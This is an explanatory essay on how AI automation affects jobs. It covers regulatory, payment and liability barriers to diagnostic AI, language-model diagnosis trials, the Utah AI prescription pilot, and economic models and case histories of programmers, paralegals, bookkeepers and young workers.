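Some of the delay has little to do with how well the machines work, because the law and the medical profession have kept the final decision for doctors since the first diagnostic programs. Vladimir Zworykin, a pioneer of television, imagined in 1962 that by 2012 a central diagnostic computer would give family doctors more time for their patients. Ackerman (2000) found in *Electronics and Health Care Revisited* that several diagnostic programs existed by 2000, but that the politics of medicine had confined them to assisting doctors, because only a doctor can make a diagnosis.

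The FDA requires the maker of an assistant, whose output a doctor has to check, to show only that the program performs as well as a product already on sale. The maker of a program that works alone has to show much more, including that it will reject any image it can't handle reliably. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few programs to have met this standard. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it needs two photographs of the back of the eye at a minimum resolution. If the photographs are poor, it stops and refers the patient to a specialist. A company that retrains an approved model has to apply again, so the models in hospitals are usually older than the best ones available.

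Payment is another obstacle, as it was for the sedation machine Sedasys. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and so does Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes. A hospital that let a machine read these scans alone would lose the whole fee while saving only part of a radiologist's salary.

Someone also has to pay when the machine is wrong. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and many insurance contracts now cover only interpretations that a doctor has reviewed. One insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry more about many errors happening at once than about the average number of errors.

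If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 in 100 chance every year of a mistake that costs $1 million, their insurer should expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never get more than 20. Now suppose they all use the same program, which has a 1 in 100 chance every year of a hidden fault that harms one patient in each hospital. The average is still 10 claims a year, but most years have none and a bad year has 1,000, which cost $1 billion. The maker of IDx-DR dealt with this risk by promising to compensate clinics for the program's errors if the clinics follow its instructions.

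These rules could change faster than the technology did. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." According to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, hospital leaders who make this argument cite breast screening results and the money they would save, and say that regulation stops them. The article argues that AI is not ready to replace radiologists "in any meaningful or scalable way". Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Katz's hospitals pay radiologists and AuntMinnie is a news site for people who work in medical imaging.

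Katz's case is strongest for screening, where most images are normal and the question is always the same. It is weaker for the rest of radiology as long as hospitals need a separate model for each question. Developers are working on models that can answer many questions about many kinds of scan, which would remove that objection. If they succeed, Hinton's forecast about image reading may come true in the late 2020s or the 2030s. Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, said in 2026 about AI wiping out radiologists' jobs, "Maybe it will eventually, but not in the last five years."

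### Language models as diagnosticians

Language models have overcome most of the faults that Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits found in diagnostic programs in 1987. Nobody has to write rules for them, they cover the whole of medicine, and they can give reasons for a diagnosis in plain English, though the model may have reached it in some other way. In 2023 ChatGPT scored close to the pass mark on the American medical licensing examination. Later models have done much better on far harder tests.

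In 2025 Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of the patient and had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. It reached the right diagnosis in about 80 per cent of cases, while experienced doctors who tried the same cases were right about 20 per cent of the time. A trauma surgeon writing on KevinMD, in *The parallel evolution of computer chess and AI in health care*, took the system's result as a sign that medical reasoning was changing in leaps. The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because Microsoft asked them not to look anything up and the journal chooses its cases because they are unusual.

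Doctors do not automatically benefit from such a model. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in 2024, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with only the usual reference works scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it, so many of the doctors who had it evidently did not take its advice when it was right. Radiologists may likewise wrongly dismiss AI, or rely on it too much, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology Without Replacing Radiologists*.

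Patients find it harder still to use language models for diagnosis. Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the problem. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, and did no better than people who used their normal methods, such as a search engine. Those using the models often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. As in the MYCIN evaluation, the computer did well when somebody competent had already gathered the facts.

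The arrangement closest to Maxmen's forecast is in Kenya. Patients at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi mostly see clinical officers, who train for fewer years than doctors. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI reported on nearly 40,000 visits, in some of which a language model checked the clinician's notes and warned of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, but the study found no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards. OpenAI, which makes the model, helped to run the study. A "medic" with a computer is now treating patients, as Maxmen expected, but in a country that has few doctors rather than one that got rid of them.

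All these studies used models that are now old, so they probably understate what the best models can do in late 2026. *Artificial intelligence and medicine*, an essay by doctors, accepts that models have beaten physicians in several comparisons but calls predictions of a takeover premature and overblown. The results are consistent with both points, since models are very good at naming a disease from a good description, but the trials provide much less evidence about how they would manage a patient over several months.

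### Prescriptions without a visit

Utah has begun to let AI make some medical decisions without a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that Nolla Health began a pilot on 5 October 2026. The company's AI can write a new prescription for acne without a doctor's visit, which Nolla says is a first in the United States. The state already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but renewals only continue treatments that a doctor chose.

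Oversight of the acne system loosens in three stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The thresholds are low by the standards of surgery. Treating 100 patients without a serious mistake would rule out only a rate of such mistakes above about 3 per cent, and treating 500 would rule out a rate above about 0.6 per cent, by the same formula that applied to robots and gallbladders. Those thresholds would be reckless for chemotherapy but may be enough for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, so most mistakes would do little harm and the patient could stop using the product.

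The pilot is a small test of the claim about adoption, the problem that has held back computer diagnosis most since the 1970s. Utah dealt with licensing by giving permission for only one condition and a few drugs, much as the FDA gave a narrow permission for IDx-DR. If the pilot stays that small, dermatologists will hardly notice the loss of mild acne cases. Maxmen's forecast would need thousands of such permissions, including many for conditions in which a mistake can kill.

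## Why jobs often outlast the tasks that machines take over

The number of radiologists in the United States grew while software became able to read scans, and the number of telephone operators more than doubled between 1920 and 1970 while AT&T replaced its switchboards with dials. Economists explain such cases in two ways. When a machine makes a service cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the remaining work takes more people than before. When all the tasks in a job have to go well, a machine that takes over some of them can make the tasks left to the worker more valuable.

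### From a lower price to the number of jobs

Suppose a machine takes over a share s of the labour needed to make each unit of a product, at negligible cost. If a law firm used to spend ten hours on a contract and now spends seven, s is 0.3. Each contract needs 1 − s times as much labour as before, and if the price falls in proportion, it costs 1 − s times the old price.

How many more contracts clients order depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If e stays constant, purchases change by the factor (1 − s)^(−e). Employment is the labour in each contract multiplied by the number of contracts, so it changes by the factor

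(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

When s is 0.3 and e is 0.5, clients order 20 per cent more contracts, which doesn't make up for the time saved, so the factor is 0.84. When e is 1.5, they order 71 per cent more, and the factor is 1.20. The table shows how many people the work needs for every 100 it needed before.

| Share of labour taken over | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
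| 30% | 84 | 100 | 120 |
| 60% | 63 | 100 | 158 |
| 90% | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row does not come from the formula. If the machine does everything, no contract needs a lawyer, however many contracts clients order.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) used the same reasoning to explain why American textile, steel and car makers took on more workers for decades while their machines improved rapidly. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour.

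This growth ended because the elasticity of demand fell. Bessen roughly estimates that it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. People with one set of clothes will buy a second when cloth gets cheaper, and later curtains, but eventually they have all the cloth they want. After that, better machines can reduce jobs in an industry even if they had added jobs for a century. American cloth mills employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of the later losses.

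The formula assumes that firms pass all their savings on to customers. If they keep the savings as profit, nobody orders more contracts, and 100 jobs become 70 whatever the elasticity. The formula also ignores the fact that wages are only part of most prices. If they make up half the price of a contract, saving 30 per cent of the labour cuts the price by only 15 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, the 100 jobs then become 89 instead of 120. The formula fits surgery badly because the surgeon's fee is only part of the bill and insured patients hardly notice a change in it.

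The formula also assumes that nothing else affects demand. Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, points out that the internet hardly changed what a good journalist does. But American newspapers had paid their journalists largely with income from local monopolies on classified advertising, which the internet ended. Nobody could have predicted the resulting job losses from a list of a journalist's tasks.

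### When every task has to succeed

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, one bad step ruins the whole product. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's conclusion that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, this "increases the value of the remaining human links".

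*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to the tasks within a single job. Imas explains the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* In the model, output equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and each task's quality is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. The employer can give a task to a machine, which does it at a fixed quality, and the worker then divides the same hours among the remaining tasks.

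Suppose a job has four tasks and a 40-hour week, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. A worker who spends ten hours on each task produces 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend 13⅓ hours on each of the other three, and their qualities multiply to about 2,370. A machine as good as the worker was, with a quality of 10, raises output to about 23,700, and one less than half as good, with a quality of 4.2, still keeps output at about 10,000.

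Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers machines will displace. The size of the effect in the example depends on quality rising in proportion to time, which is often untrue. A proofreader who spends twice as long on a page does not find twice as many errors. The model also cannot predict employment without an assumption about demand. If each worker produces twice as much and customers want no more than before, the employer needs half as many workers, however valuable each has become.

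Imas also concludes that a company has far more reason to automate a task when it is the only one left in a job. Suppose the automation costs $10 million. The company saves the worker's whole salary if no other tasks remain, but still has to pay the worker if there are 19 others. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores but do seven or eight different things. This also fits the losses of freelance writers, whose clients often buy a single task.

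### More code, but few more releases

Programming is the best place to test whether the remaining human tasks limit how fast work gets done, because AI has advanced further there than in other work and software companies record each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

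| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. People still have to review the changes and decide what to release.

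Demirer and colleagues describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another and is a different number from the elasticity of demand. They estimate it at 0.25 between the output of each stage and the human effort at the next, which is very low. A simplified version with a single stage, in which code and human review count equally, shows what that implies. If AI multiplies the amount of code by x and people do no more reviewing than before, the amount of finished software changes by the factor

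(½ × x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. When x is 2.8, the factor is 1.24, and it would be only 1.26 even if the amount of code were unlimited. Better coding tools alone would therefore add almost nothing more, and further gains would have to come from faster review.

The comparison is not an experiment, so developers who take up a new tool may be starting a busy period anyway. Demirer and colleagues compared them with developers who had been equally active for the previous 12 weeks, and found no similar jump when they tested coding tools that do not use AI.

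Researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Either would keep demand from rising with supply, so the flat usage is a bad sign for programmers' jobs. But the study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which many programmers work on. In February 2026 Greg Ip of *The Wall Street Journal* argued that evidence that AI was destroying jobs was lacking and that software employment was at a record high, according to Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now* (2026).

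### Paralegals after 2011

In March 2011 John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* that software was taking over discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* (2011) reprints his comparison of costs. In 1978 five television studios spent more than $2.2 million examining six million documents, much of it on lawyers and paralegals. In January 2011 a Californian company helped to analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. After inflation, the cost per document had fallen by about 95 per cent.

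Mike Lynch, whose company Autonomy sold such software, told Markoff that one lawyer would be enough for work that had once needed 500. *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost* (Recht, 2011) quotes him as adding that the newest programs could halve the number again. In January 2013 the Associated Press reported that lawyers were using software for work that paralegals had done.

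The forecast was reasonable about what the software could do. In one study, software found 95 per cent of the relevant documents and people found 51 per cent, according to ComplexDiscovery, a site about legal technology. But the number of paralegals and legal assistants in the United States rose 36 per cent, from about 277,000 in 2012, according to Athens Tech's *Paralegal Studies*, to 376,200 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. That was about twice the growth in total American employment.

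The forecast's weak point was its claim about how much of paralegals' work the software could do. Paralegals also interview witnesses, obtain sworn statements, file papers with the court and help lawyers at trial. Cheaper searching may have added to their work by letting firms afford to search more documents, which would fit a demand elasticity above 1. But companies were also storing far more emails and files, and law firms may have moved work from lawyers to cheaper paralegals. The job counts can't separate these causes, so they show that the forecast of decline was wrong but not that the software created the jobs.

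Official forecasts for paralegal jobs also varied. The Bureau projected growth of 17 per cent for 2012–22, 8 per cent for 2014–24 and 15 per cent for 2016–26, according to Athens Tech and the ABA Journal's *Technology has not replaced need for paralegals*. The 8 per cent forecast was far too low. For 2024–34 the Bureau projects only 600 more jobs, because it expects AI to make research and drafting more efficient. Those tasks take up much more of a paralegal's day than searching through documents for a lawsuit, so the earlier growth is a poor guide to the next ten years.

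### Bookkeepers and accountants after the spreadsheet

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. When someone changed one number, it recalculated the whole table, a job clerks had done by hand. According to Evans, Dan Bricklin, one of its creators, has described accountants using it to finish month-long projects in a few days. A ranking of occupations by exposure to computers would have put accountants near the top, and in 2013 Frey and Osborne still gave them a 0.94 probability of computerisation and bookkeeping clerks 0.98.

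The United States has about 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and about 600,000 more accountants, according to the radio programme *Planet Money*, which the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* cites. An accountant named Sneider said on the programme that clients began asking for more. "You could play the what-if game," he said, working out what would happen if a business hired more staff or charged less. The transcript is on the website of the radio station WFAE (2015).

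The growth in accounting jobs came partly from cheaper calculation and partly from new accounting rules, which Evans notes led to a one-off surge in hiring. Most of these jobs did not go to the people who lost clerical work, since accountants typically need a bachelor's degree and clerks do not. In 2025 the median pay was $83,680 for accountants and auditors and $50,670 for clerks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*.

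The number of clerks fell slowly, from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, or about 1 per cent a year, according to Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025). At that rate, employers can shrink the workforce mostly by not replacing people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which gets a higher total because it counts jobs rather than people, puts the number at 1,532,400 in 2025 and expects it to fall another 6 per cent by 2035. It still expects about 144,100 openings a year as clerks retire or change occupation. The Bureau's *Accountants and Auditors* projects that employment of accountants will grow 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034.

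As spreadsheets came into use, a third of bookkeeping jobs disappeared, while the number of accountants grew. A forecast in 1979 that spreadsheets would eliminate either occupation would have been wrong.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

The clerks who remained in 2018 earned more than clerks had in 1980. Computers also took over many of the tasks of stock clerks, who keep track of goods in shops and warehouses, but stock clerks earned less in 2018 than in 1980.

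| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the different outcomes for bookkeeping and stock clerks to which tasks computers removed. Bookkeeping clerks lost simple work, such as recording transactions, and kept the work of solving problems in the accounts. Fewer people can do that work, so inflation-adjusted pay rose and employment fell. Stock clerks lost their most skilled work, such as computing prices and checking records against goods, and kept counting and shelving. Almost anyone can do those tasks, so more people entered the occupation and inflation-adjusted pay fell.

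They tested this on 303 occupations. To avoid relying on their own opinions, they counted a task as expert if its official description used rare words specific to a field, such as engineering or masonry. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared. Occupations that lost easy tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers relative to the rest of the economy, and occupations that lost expert tasks did the reverse.

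The loss of bookkeeping jobs has a simpler explanation, which Autor and Thompson acknowledge. Their model assumes that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's work is above 1. If businesses already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, demand would be less elastic than that, and the formula would predict job losses without any change in expertise. This would not by itself explain why bookkeepers' pay rose. The spread of large shops and warehouses probably also contributed to the growth in stock clerk jobs. The pattern across 303 occupations is better evidence than either occupation alone.

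The theory implies lower pay for established writers, as Frey and Osborne forecast in 2023, because composing clear prose was the expert part of much commercial writing and a language model now does it.

### Young workers

A rising standard of expertise hurts people who have not acquired any yet. New lawyers, analysts and programmers usually begin with the easier tasks, and AI is taking over many of those. If Autor and Thompson are right, the harm should appear first among beginners, even in occupations whose total employment is stable.

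Some of the evidence fits, including the 19 per cent gap that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found among young Americans in exposed occupations. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in total headcount.

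A forecaster who looks only at total employment can miss a fall in hiring for years. Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts, loses 10 a year and replaces them all with graduates. If it starts hiring only five a year, it still has 95 analysts after the first year, but it has halved its openings for graduates.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a cause affecting all young people. Frank and colleagues found that the decline in American graduates' entry into work began before ChatGPT's release, which raises a similar doubt about whether AI caused it.

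The American and French studies compare jobs exposed to AI with other jobs, so a general slump in youth hiring cannot by itself explain their results. A slump that hit technology and finance harder could explain them, because those industries are also highly exposed. AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of the wider economy. If AI is reducing this hiring, firms may run short of experienced staff in ten years because they will have trained too few people.

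### When machines can do the remaining tasks too

Both explanations for the survival of jobs assume that machines leave something for people to do. After VisiCalc, accountants moved on to answering their clients' what-if questions, which a spreadsheet could not do by itself but a language model can. The same model can also search documents, draft a contract and check its own draft, whereas a company that automated legal discovery in 2011 needed different software, or a person, for each of the other steps. AI agents' rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index, which scores whole freelance projects, also suggest that machines may leave less for people to do.

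By this formula, jobs could disappear abruptly. With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of jobs triples when a machine takes over 90 per cent of the labour, but falls to zero when it takes over the last 10 per cent as well. A reader commenting on Imas's essay saw the same danger in the O-ring model. White-collar workers would become more and more valuable as machines took over their tasks, and companies would have little reason to automate a job fully until only one or two tasks were left. They would then replace the worker overnight.

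Machines might take over a job's remaining tasks without doing them better than people. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that a company may give AI a step that people do better if AI also does the steps before and after it. One plausible reason is that handing work to a person and back takes time. If a person could do the middle step of a report perfectly in 10 minutes but first needed 20 minutes to read the machine's work so far, the company might prefer the machine's slightly worse version. They also find that AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones. This weakens the argument that people will keep whatever they are best at.

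People who doubt that jobs will end this way often appeal to history. Bessen checked the 271 occupations in the 1950 census and found that automation had eliminated only one, elevator operator, by 2010. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an occupation counts as surviving if anybody still does it. Telephone operators count, even though their number fell by more than 90 per cent after 1970. Earlier machines also could not do most office tasks, so their history doesn't show what happens when a machine can. Bessen limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, because after that markets might be saturated and AI might completely replace people in many more occupations.

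Jobs can also last because of obstacles other than the tasks themselves, such as legal rules. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, allows for resources that cannot grow with the number of machines, and lists rules restricting the automation of certain occupations as a possible addition. Medicine already has such rules, including Medicare's rules on who must read a scan. A surgeon's job also includes physical work that no robot can yet do alone. Writers and programmers have much less protection, because they need no licence and their finished work is a computer file. They might still keep some work through comparative advantage while computing is scarce, but possibly at lower pay.

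Some of the best-known forecasters have become more cautious. According to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he was "delighted" to be wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic now expects AI to replace large parts of jobs rather than whole ones. Amodei's forecast is about how much of a job AI can do, so it could stop holding as the models improve.

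Programming should provide an early test. If AI learns to review code and decide what is ready for users as well as it writes code, the number of releases should start to catch up with the number of commits. Employers would need programmers only for whatever work was left, and the number of programmers could fall even if demand for software kept growing. If releases stay far behind, their pace still depends on people, whose work will probably remain valuable.
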